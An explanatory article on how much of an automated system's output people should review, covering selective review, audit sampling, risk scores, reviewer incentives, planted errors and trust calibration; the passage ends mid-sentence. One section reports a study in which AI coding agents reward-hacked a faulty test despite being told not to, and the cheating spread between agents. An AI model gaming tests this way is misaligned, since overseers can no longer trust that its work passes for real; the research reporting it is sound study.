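# Reviewing Every Automated Decision or Only the Risky Ones: Degrees of Human Oversight

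## What it means to review all, some or none of a system's decisions

Human oversight of automated decisions means having people watch the decisions that software makes, or drafts for others to make, and step in when something goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe it as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judge it by whether harm becomes rarer or milder. Banks, insurers, hospitals, welfare offices and software firms that automate decisions must choose how much of the output a person reviews.

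Suppose a lender's software drafts 10,000 decisions a month on small loans, and 300 of them are wrong. Each check takes six minutes, and a reviewer catches the mistake in 80 per cent of the wrong drafts they check. This percentage is called the detection rate.

Under full manual review, a person checks every draft before it takes effect. Reviewers spend 1,000 hours a month, or about six full-time jobs, and correct 240 of the 300 errors. Under selective review, a person checks only the drafts that a rule or score marks as risky, and the rest take effect unchecked. If the software marks 1,000 drafts that contain 210 of the errors, reviewers spend 100 hours and correct 168.

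In audit sampling, every draft takes effect and a person later checks a random sample, say 200. The sample contains about six errors, and the auditor notices about five. Correcting those five helps very few borrowers, but the lender is paying for an estimate of the error rate. Finding five errors in 200 drafts suggests that between 1 and 6 per cent of all drafts are wrong, or slightly more if auditors miss some errors. With no review, all 300 errors stand until somebody complains.

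| Regime | Drafts checked | Hours | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual review | 10,000 | 1,000 | 240 | 60 |
| Selective review | 1,000 | 100 | 168 | 132 |
| Audit sampling | 200 | 20 | about 5 | about 295 |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

These invented figures make full manual review look better than it would be, because they leave out the correct drafts that reviewers spoil. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that this happens in practice, and cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. If the lender's reviewers wrongly change 1 per cent of the correct drafts they see, full manual review creates 97 new errors and ends the month with 157 wrong decisions. Selective review creates about 8 new errors and ends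 with 140 wrong decisions, using a tenth of the labour.

The lender can also combine regimes by auditing a random sample of the drafts that selective review leaves unread. Those 9,000 drafts contain 90 errors. The rarer the errors, the larger the sample the lender needs. If a share p of the drafts is wrong and errors are independent, n random checks find at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the lender's error rate of 1 per cent, 299 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. At a rate of one in a thousand, the same chance requires 2,995 checks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which does this kind of calculation for research produced by AI, concludes that auditors looking for rare failures need to follow warning signs. It also recommends keeping some audits random, since only a random sample shows whether the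 overall error rate is rising.

Full manual review can turn into selective review without anyone deciding to make the change. In the mathematical model of *Queue & AI* (2026), each minute spent on one draft delays every draft behind it. A reviewer with a long queue therefore needs stronger grounds for suspicion before looking closely at a draft, and more drafts pass unread.

### When the check happens, who can stop a decision, and who answers for it

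How many outputs a person checks is often confused with other choices, such as when to check them. A loan officer who reads a draft before the payment can stop it, but three months later the officer can only try to recover the money. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a radiologist corrects one AI-written report about one patient, from systemic oversight, in which developers study results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Unequal treatment of a group of applicants may become obvious only across a month of files, so a lender that reads every draft beforehand still has reason to look at the totals afterwards.

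A person may also have to approve each decision, or may only supervise, with the power to intervene. If that person does nothing, a loan is withheld in the first case and paid out in the second. Engineers call the approver a human in the loop and the supervisor a human on the loop. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, attributes most disputes about human oversight to confusion about which of these roles people mean. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction for agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps. An approver steps in when the agent reaches a failure, a risky state or an action that needs consent, while an observer can only read an activity log and switch the agent off.

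People who are required to approve a system's decisions may not review each one carefully. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests in a row, and attackers may learn to exploit it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind in which researchers anticipate attacks designed to cause this fatigue.

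Requiring a loan officer to sign every decision establishes who is formally responsible, but little else. An officer who receives 100 drafts an hour has 36 seconds for each. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, because they make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The legal idea of meaningful human involvement addresses this problem by requiring reviewers to have the authority, competence and information to change a decision.

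### Risk, risk tiers and risk scores

Selective review requires a measure of risk, usually the probability of an error times the harm it would do. A draft with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and €5,000 at stake has a risk of €100. A draft with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and €300 at stake has a risk of €30, so the draft that is less likely to be wrong is the higher priority for review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports Microsoft's position that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, which reflects both factors.

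Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls probability times consequence a simple but insufficient definition of risk, because a risk-averse decision maker gives extreme losses more weight than they have in an average. A lender that could absorb a thousand losses of €300 but would not survive a single loss of €300,000 should not treat the two cases as equal.

The harm from an error depends on whether the lender notices it in time and whether it can be undone. Suppose the lender notices an error in time with probability d, correcting it costs h, and an unnoticed error costs H. The average harm per error is d × h + (1 − d) × H. For the €5,000 loan, with a correction cost of €100, that comes to €590 if the lender notices nine errors in ten and €4,510 if it notices one in ten. If nobody can undo the payment, the harm is €5,000 whether or not the lender notices the error. Wrong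 approvals can also be easier to notice than wrong refusals, because a bad loan may show up as a missed repayment, while a sound applicant whom the software refuses goes elsewhere and the lender may never hear of it.

"Risk-based oversight" can mean assigning risk tiers to uses of a system or risk scores to its individual outputs. A risk tier is a class that covers a whole use, such as hiring or spam filtering, and determines how much oversight that use gets. A risk score is a number given to a single output, which goes to a person if the score is above a set threshold. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses tiers to classify whole agent systems and sets out stricter controls for those with more autonomy.

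*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes that a system accept a document when its confidence score reaches a threshold and send it to a reviewer otherwise. Low scores trigger review because lower confidence means higher risk. Analysts choose the threshold on one set of documents and test it on another, and they may not relax it after seeing the errors. If no threshold meets every constraint, including the reviewers' capacity, the system does not qualify to run without review.

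The risk tier of a use can differ from the risk score of a single output. Suppose lending is in a high tier, where a person must review every decision. An application for €300 from a customer with ten years of clean repayments may still score close to zero, and reviewing it adds little. A draft hospital booking that delays a cancer patient's scan by two months is dangerous, even though booking appointments looks like low-tier work. Scores can also miss errors, because if the software that wrote the draft also scores it, a mistake made with high confidence stays below the review threshold. An organisation can use both, setting the strictness of the threshold by tier and using scores to sort the outputs within each use.

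In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) offer a tiered scheme. They rate each use of AI low, medium or high for how much the AI's output influences the decision, and again for the consequence of a wrong decision. The consequence rating accounts for severity, probability and the chance of detecting the error before it does harm. The two ratings form a grid with five levels of risk, which they map to three forms of oversight. Their worked examples follow.

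| Use | Weight of AI output | Consequence of error | Risk | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loan approval | High | High | High | Human in command: a loan officer holds final authority and can pause the system |
| Predicting which students may fail | High | Medium | Medium-high | Human in the loop: a counsellor or teacher reviews before acting |
| Scheduling patients | Medium | Low | Low-medium | Human on the loop: staff monitor and step in at anomalies |

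The scheme is a proposal. Its authors assign the ratings themselves and do not measure whether the recommended oversight catches more errors than other arrangements would. The boundaries between categories are also loose, since the general discussion puts credit approval under human-in-the-loop review, while the worked example puts bank loans under human in command. The grid has no separate category for selective review. It appears under human on the loop, in an example where software processes most reports of non-serious side effects from clinical trials and passes the ones it cannot handle to people.

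*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and similar controls. It finds many architectures and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic operation.

### Misses, false alarms and automation bias

A filter that picks drafts for review can let a wrong draft through (a miss, or false negative) or send a correct one to a reviewer (a false alarm, or false positive). The lender's filter marked 1,000 drafts, including 210 of the 300 that were wrong. Its recall, the share of wrong drafts that it marks, is therefore 70 per cent, and its miss rate is 30 per cent. Its precision, the share of marked drafts that are wrong, is 210 out of 1,000, or 21 per cent. Reviewers then catch 80 per cent of the errors that reach them. The share of all errors corrected is the product of the filter's recall and the reviewers'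 detection rate, 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. With 3,000 drafts marked, the filter might find 270 errors, which raises recall to 90 per cent but cuts precision to 9 per cent. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, warns that systems built to minimise misses above all else tend to produce frequent false alarms, and that users then ignore them or turn them off. Precision also falls when errors become rarer. If the lender's software improves tenfold, to 30 errors a month, while the filter keeps the same recall and still marks about 8 per cent of the correct drafts, reviewers will find 21 wrong drafts among some 830 marked, a precision of 2.5 per cent.

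Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other evidence. The FAA standard separates errors of omission, where the user fails to notice that the automation has failed, from errors of commission, where the user accepts its decision without cross-checking or against contrary evidence. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 wrong drafts when they judge the application without seeing the software's verdict, but only 60 when they see the verdict first, then seeing it first makes them miss 20 more. According to the standard, early training may reduce commission errors among new users but is less likely to reduce omissions or the errors of experts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires approvers to form their judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, which uses some of the time the software saves.

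Reliance means acting on a system's output, regardless of how one feels about the system. An overworked loan officer, for example, can distrust a draft and still accept it. Systemic trust is confidence in an institution or process as a whole among people who cannot check its individual decisions, such as most borrowers.

### Origins in research on automation

Engineers long treated automation as a binary choice between a person and a machine for each task, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Graduated scales go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 MIT report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. Their scale has ten levels. In the later version that the FAA printed, the computer offers no help at the lowest level and acts alone at the highest. In between, it may act once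 the user approves, act unless the user vetoes in time, or act first and inform the user afterwards. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA standard advises against going beyond suggesting a preferred action, an early form of the risk tier.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the model by applying levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that the engineer David Kaber, in a review, criticised the levels for not identifying who is responsible for outcomes. In a 2000 comment reproduced by STS Roundtable, Sheridan said people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The scale also describes how a person and a machine share one kind of task, whereas selective review mixes levels within a task.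 For example, one loan goes out automatically and the next waits for approval.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, asked whether people can do the checking at all. She observed that designers of process plants and flight decks automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, including watching the machine. Vigilance studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She noted that making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators are also asked to check a machine that was installed because it does the job better than they do.

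Some of this applies less to paperwork, because a loan file can wait until someone has read it, while a plant operator cannot follow a fast computer's decisions in real time. Her point about skill applies more directly. Knowledge fades without use, and automating the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. A loan officer who reviews only doubtful files rarely sees the ordinary ones that would make a doubtful file stand out.

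## When checking an output is worth its cost

Whether a check is worth making depends on the probability p that an output is wrong, the loss L if a wrong output takes effect, the share d of wrong outputs that reviewers detect, and the cost c of one check. Without a check, the organisation can expect to lose p × L. With a check, it pays c and can still expect to lose p × (1 − d) × L, because reviewers miss some errors. The check is therefore worth making if p × d × L exceeds c, or equivalently if p exceeds c / (d × L).

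Suppose a company's software produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A check costs $5, reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors in the outputs they check, and each error that takes effect costs $400. A check breaks even when the output's probability of being wrong is 5 / (0.8 × 400), or about 1.6 per cent. The average output has only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, so checking it costs more than it saves. Reviewing every output costs $50,000 in checks plus $8,000 for the 20 errors that reviewers miss, compared with $40,000 for no review.

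A risk score changes the result if it separates good outputs from bad. Suppose the riskiest tenth holds 60 of the errors, so that 6 per cent of its outputs are wrong, against 0.4 per cent of the rest. Reviewing only that tenth then lowers the total cost to $25,800. If the score is useless, the tenth holds 10 errors, the same as a random tenth, and the total cost is $41,800. The tenth must hold at least 16 errors for the $5,000 spent on checks to pay for itself.

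| Regime | Cost of checks | Errors left | Total at $400 per error | Total at $2,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 100 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Full manual review | $50,000 | 20 | $58,000 | $90,000 |
| Selective review, useful score | $5,000 | 52 | $25,800 | $109,000 |
| Selective review, useless score | $5,000 | 92 | $41,800 | $189,000 |

If each error costs $2,000, the break-even probability falls to 0.3 per cent. The outputs outside the riskiest tenth are then worth checking on average, and full manual review ($90,000) costs less than the same selective scheme ($109,000). With these figures, reviewing only the riskiest tenth is the cheapest of the three regimes when an error costs between about $104 and $1,406.

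The company could also respond to the higher loss by lowering the threshold. If the safest half of the outputs holds only 5 errors, reviewing the other half costs $25,000 and leaves 24 errors, for a total of $73,000. That is cheaper than reading everything, but the score must identify very safe outputs as well as very risky ones.

If reviewers also introduce errors into 1 per cent of the correct outputs they see, as the lender's reviewers did, and each new error costs $2,000, full manual review adds 99 errors. Its total cost rises to $288,000, which is more than the cost of no review. The selective scheme adds about 9 errors and costs $127,800 in total. A high loss per error therefore supports full manual review only if reviewers rarely introduce errors.

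### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers face the same choice with incoming parts. Deming (1989), in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, bases the decision on two costs: k1, the cost of testing a part, and k2, the cost of dismantling, repairing and retesting a product that fails because of a bad part. If the defective share is below k1/k2 even in the worst delivery, the factory should test no parts. If it is above k1/k2 even in the best delivery, the factory should test every part. This is the cost rule above with a detection rate of 100 per cent.

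One of his examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit, at 30 cents each, although only one or two in 10,000 were defective. Replacing a bad circuit later cost 100 times as much, so testing would have paid only if more than one circuit in 100 was bad. The unnecessary tests cost $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits, nearly a tenth of the cost of making it.

A New York bank was in the opposite position. Checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500 on average, and one transaction in 1,000 was wrong. The break-even rate was one in 2,000, so Deming recommended checking everything. But he added that checkers of such work may find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best. If they find half, the break-even rate rises to one in 1,000, the same as the bank's error rate, and checking no longer saves money.

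Deming's rule rests on several assumptions:

- The factory considers one kind of part at a time.
- It tests the final product before shipping it.
- A bad part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does.
- The supplier provides replacements for bad parts.

The final test matters most for automated decisions because it catches every bad part at a known cost, whereas a wrongly refused loan may never be discovered. Deming warned that once a faulty product reaches a customer, repair is a small part of the cost, and nobody can estimate the lost business.

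The rule has no middle option because it applies to a process in statistical control, meaning one whose defect rate varies only by chance around a steady average. Every part has the same probability of being bad, so if one is worth testing, they all are, and testing a sample gives no information about the untested parts. Selective review therefore helps only if the organisation has some other sign of which items are bad. In the worked example, using a useless score to choose a tenth of the items for review puts the total cost exactly one-tenth of the way from that of no review to that of full manual review. The useful score lowers that total by $16,000.

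Papadakis, an engineer who worked on inspection technology, found that practice agreed with the rule in several manufacturing cases. Deming aimed to improve a process until inspection could stop, but in several of these cases the manufacturers still had to inspect everything after a long time.

Deming described a process as being in a state of chaos if its quality swings unpredictably to either side of the break-even point. He observed that if each delivery came with a label stating its share of defects, the factory could apply the rule to one delivery at a time. A risk score is an attempt to supply such a label for each automated output. Deliveries have no such labels, so Deming recommended rules by Joyce Orsini. The factory tests everything if a missed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as a test, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, it tests 200 items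 and accepts the rest only if all 200 are good. A company that has just installed a new model, and does not yet know how often it makes mistakes, could treat the first batches this way.

Even when the rule calls for no testing, a factory still has to inspect some parts. SPC for Excel's training newsletter *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that the rule applies only while the supplier's process stays in control, so the factory must inspect enough parts to know that it does.

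### Rare errors are easier to miss

So far d has been a fixed number, but people become worse at finding things as those things become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), Wolfe and colleagues were the first to study it in visual search. Earlier research on vigilance had suggested something similar, but with signals that appeared only briefly. A medical image stays in view until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, and so does a draft decision.

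Untrained observers can miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of displays or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Becker and colleagues cite studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners too. Real targets are often much rarer than those in the laboratory. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put the prevalence of targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1 per cent.

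The effect can reverse the result of the worked example. With the useful score, 6 per cent of the outputs that reviewers see are wrong, compared with 1 per cent under full manual review. Suppose reviewers still catch 80 per cent of the errors they see under the selective scheme but only 50 per cent under full manual review. At $2,000 per error, full manual review then costs $150,000 instead of $90,000, and the selective scheme is cheaper at $109,000. Full manual review remains cheaper only if its reviewers catch more than about 70 per cent of the errors. These detection rates are invented, and miss rates for X-ray images should not be used for loan files. Still, an organisation that measures d on a queue with many errors should not assume the same rate for a queue with few.

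Obvious remedies have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues review experiments in which researchers used eye tracking to show people which parts of the display they had not looked at, split the display in two, or made people wait before answering. None of these removed the effect. Having two people search gave mixed results. Larger rewards for rare targets help, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* prevalence influenced performance more than reward did.

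Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays, and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention. Other researchers think people stop searching too early or demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. Approval fatigue, which researchers have also measured in people who supervise software agents, can lower d further over a long session.

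### The price of attention

Employers can try to pay reviewers to be more attentive, but this gets more expensive as the software improves. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. When AI errors are rare, a reviewer who accepts every output is almost always right, so paying for correct results barely rewards careful checking.

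Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. In their model, the employer cannot observe effort and sees only whether the final output is correct. In a simple case, a reviewer who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of the errors, at a personal cost of e²/2 dollars per output. The employer pays R dollars for each correct output. Effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p, so a little more effort raises expected pay at a rate of R × p and the reviewer's cost at a rate of e. The reviewer stops adding effort when these rates are equal, at e = R × p.

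To get an effort of 0.8, the employer has to set R at 0.8 / p. That is $8 per correct output if the AI errs 10 per cent of the time, $80 if it errs 1 per cent of the time and $800 if it errs 0.1 per cent of the time. The effort costs the reviewer 32 cents in every case, but it is worth less to the employer as the error rate falls. At an error rate of 1 per cent and a loss of $400 per error, catching 80 per cent of the errors is worth $3.20 per output, far less than the $80 needed to obtain that effort.

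More elaborate pay schemes do not solve the problem. Yin and colleagues show that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Random spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy and comparisons between reviewers also tie pay to accuracy, and under any such scheme the required pay grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. However, the proven minimum for these more general schemes rises more slowly.

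The model makes the strong assumptions that reviewers care only about money and effort, that they know the AI's error rate, and that the employer cannot fine them for a missed error. A doctor who fears harming a patient has other reasons to pay attention, although according to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone will not keep reviewers attentive when the AI rarely fails. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead models workers who misjudge what the AI can do, which affects how much effort they make and whether a better AI improves the joint result.

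According to the Wharton summary, a rational manager may respond to the paradox by delaying a better system, relying on the AI and accepting occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people can focus on the weak spots. A good risk score has the same benefit because it concentrates errors in a queue where they are common enough to be worth looking for.

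Paying people to intervene can make them intervene too often. In an experiment reported in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a flat bonus reduced participants' reliance on AI from 0.22 to 0.15 on tasks where people did better than the AI, as the researchers had hoped, but it also cut reliance from 0.73 to 0.30 on tasks where the AI did better. Some participants said they solved tasks themselves just to collect the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. In a review department, this kind of bonus could lead reviewers to spoil more correct outputs.

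### Planting known errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting some errors in the queue and paying a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the AI makes. In the simple case above, if 5 per cent of outputs contain planted errors, a bonus of $16 produces an effort of 0.8. The expected cost is 64 cents per output (0.05 × $16 × 0.8), however reliable the AI becomes. In tests with reviewers whose behaviour matched the model's assumptions, the method reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for about 80 per cent less money on survey data and about 70 per cent less on protein data.

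Planted errors can also make real ones easier to find. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L-like shapes. Only a tenth of the displays contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, whether in one block or scattered through the session. False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent, whereas an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues had raised both detections and false alarms.

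The benefit depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the real ones. When participants searched for either a T or an O, detection of each letter improved in line with how often the researchers had planted it. Eye tracking showed that people looked preferentially at items with the planted target's features, rather than examining more items. Reviewers at a lender that plants only false incomes may therefore get better at noticing those but keep missing forged identities. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that people have already corrected, which look natural but are limited in supply, or mixing them with artificial ones.

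Airports test their baggage screeners with the Threat Image Projection system, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies screeners who spot it that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

The same practice measures the detection rate. If a company plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 38, its estimate of d is 76 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 63 to 86 per cent. Errors planted directly in the review queue test only the reviewers. To test the risk score as well, the company has to plant errors before scoring and count how many reach a person. It must also withdraw any uncaught errors before they take effect.

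### Auditing the outputs that nobody reviews

The company needs a random audit sample to estimate how many real errors remain in the unread outputs, because planted errors do not measure this. Lawyers who search large document collections call such a sample an elusion test. If a fraction p of the unread outputs are wrong, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so an auditor who finds no errors in 300 outputs can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent are wrong. One error in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

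Even when a sample contains no errors, the unread outputs may still contain costly ones. In the worked example, an error rate of 1 per cent among the 9,000 unread outputs would mean 90 errors, which would cost $36,000 at $400 each.

Auditors miss errors too, so they measure the share of outputs in which they find an error, p × d. If they work with the same care as the reviewers would, this figure can be used directly in the cost rule, under which more review pays if p × d exceeds c / L. At $400 per error, c / L is 1.25 per cent, and a clean sample of 240 is enough to conclude that reading the rest would not pay on average. At $2,000 per error, c / L is 0.25 per cent, and the company needs a clean sample of 1,200, which costs $6,000. It would probably not get one, because with 40 errors among the 9,000 outputs, auditors would find about four in such a sample, which would suggest that the threshold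 is too high.

### Errors that spread, drift or escape the score

The cost rule treats each error as a separate event, but AI agents that read one another's work can copy mistakes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a test to pass it. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and told them not to write code just to pass it. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated anyway. The rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, and 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work.

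Cheating still spread when a reviewer caught it. Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing it. The term p × d × L assumes that an error does no harm once a reviewer catches it, but here the rejected cheats still did harm. In networks of 256 agents, 30 per cent were cheating after three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent when they posted warnings about the faulty test. An organisation whose agents share their work should remove rejected outputs from view or explain what is wrong with them.

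It is unclear how far this applies elsewhere, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, no agent cheated on a second problem.

Correlation between errors also affects audits. A random sample of last month's outputs still gives a fair estimate for last month, but one copied mistake can make the next month very different. Auditing a few complete batches for convenience is also risky. If 300 outputs come from ten batches of 30, and errors within a batch have a correlation of 0.2, the sample is worth only about 44 independent checks. If the audit finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is then nearly 7 per cent instead of 1 per cent. But correlation also makes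 an error in one output a reason to check others from the same batch, whatever their scores.

Error rates can also change over time. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that a provider's update to a model can silently change how the model behaves throughout an application. Suppose an update to the company's software creates 100 more errors, all with low risk scores. Reviewers still see 60 errors in their queue, so they don't notice the change. But at $400 per error, the additional errors raise the cost of the selective scheme from $25,800 to $65,800.

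Deming's remedy for drift is to chart defects over time, with each point covering enough items to average three or four defects. Before the update, auditors checking 200 unread outputs a month would find fewer than one error, so each point would take five months. Plotting a point every month would require about 1,000 checks a month, costing $5,000. That is as much as the company spends on selective review itself, and it would reduce the saving from $14,200 to $9,200.

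A score based on the software's own confidence misses confident mistakes, and these may be common. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that agents built on language models frequently misstate their confidence. A score based on independent information, such as the size of a payment or a mismatch with another record, may catch some of these mistakes. The report also describes failures caused by interactions between agents. Two agents might each approve a reasonable refund for the same purchase, and a reviewer who reads either decision alone would find nothing wrong.

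## Trust as a yes-or-no question, and trust in the whole system

The simplest way to decide how much of a system's output people should check is to make a single judgment about whether the system is trustworthy. If it isn't, a person checks every output, and if it is, every output takes effect unchecked.

The lender's software gets 300 of 10,000 drafts wrong each month. Reading every draft because the software isn't trusted takes 1,000 hours, while trusting it and reading none leaves all 300 errors uncorrected. Neither approach uses the filter, which picks out a tenth of the drafts containing 210 of the errors. A single yes-or-no answer suits only the kind of process behind Deming's all-or-none rule, where every item is equally likely to be bad.

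### Flipping from one answer to the other

An organisation that treats trust in an automated system as a yes-or-no question can respond to new evidence only by switching its answer. Psychologists have studied what prompts such a switch in individuals. They call a reluctance to use algorithms "algorithm aversion" and a preference for algorithmic over human advice "algorithm appreciation".

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) describes the best-known results on both sides. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who learned that an algorithm makes mistakes often avoided it, even though its advice was better than their own. People who had no feedback on its performance were indifferent or preferred it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that 88 per cent of participants in one experiment chose an algorithm's advice over a person's, but that algorithm was almost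 perfect.

Sele and Chugunova asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a maths test. Participants could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were similarly accurate, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles. Even when they could not change the estimate, they chose the model 66 per cent of the time.

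These results suggest that people start out willing to rely on software and become less willing when they watch it fail. Just knowing that it makes errors seems to matter less, since the Zurich participants knew the model's typical error and still preferred it. The experiments tested individuals making low-stakes guesses, and a bank with a risk committee may react more slowly.

Early results are also a poor basis for a yes-or-no decision about trust. Suppose two branches install the lender's software and each manager reads the first 30 drafts. At an error rate of 3 per cent, the chance that all 30 are correct is 0.97^30, or 40 per cent. If managers stop checking after a clean run and check everything after finding a mistake, there is a 48 per cent chance that one branch will check nothing and the other everything, even though their software is identical. A clean run is also weak evidence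 of accuracy, because it is compatible with an error rate as high as 9.5 per cent.

### Matching reliance to reliability

The alternative is to rely on each output only as far as it is likely to be right. John Lee and Katrina See set out this idea in a 2004 article on trust in automation. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, where people accept wrong outputs, and too little leads to under-reliance, where they reject correct ones.

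Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured both errors as trust rose and fell. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and could then change their own answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Sixty graduates answered school science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. The AI was right 71 per cent of the time, or 64 per cent in a version that overstated its confidence.

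The researchers looked at cases where the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's. Over-reliance was highest when trust was 9 or 10, with doctors accepting 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent at lower trust. Under-reliance was highest when trust was below 5, with doctors rejecting 68 per cent of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent at higher trust.

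Across the three versions of the experiment, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. The researchers calculated these correlations from averages at each level of trust, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would across individual decisions. They also pooled everyone's decisions, so part of the pattern may reflect differences between trusting and distrusting people. Still, the pattern appeared among both doctors and lay people, and a yes-or-no policy pushes reviewers towards the two ends of the trust scale, where participants made the most mistakes.

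Srinivasan and Thomason then tried adjusting the AI's responses as trust changed. When trust fell below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer, which cut under-reliance by 13 to 31 per cent in those cases. When trust rose above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which cut over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent. Giving the supporting reasons every time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance at high trust, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce under-reliance.

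An employer would find this hard to copy. The researchers could not reliably infer trust from people's behavior, so they had to ask for a rating after every problem. Participants also learned immediately whether each answer was right, whereas a loan officer may wait months to find out, or never find out.

### What an average hides

Calibration is harder when a system's reliability varies from task to task in ways people do not expect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants. The researchers used each model's six answers to each question to calculate how often a single attempt is right and how often the model gets a whole set right when it attempts each of the four variants four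 times.

The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but they got all 16 attempts in a set right only 86 per cent of the time on average. Models with similar single-attempt scores can differ much more in consistency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt and 29.4 points behind on getting all 16 right.

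The gap between 97 and 86 per cent is smaller than evenly scattered errors would produce. If every answer had the same 3 per cent chance of being wrong, a model would complete only about 60 per cent of the sets. The errors therefore bunch on particular questions, and bunching is what makes selective review possible. Part of it follows the type of task, as these three models show:

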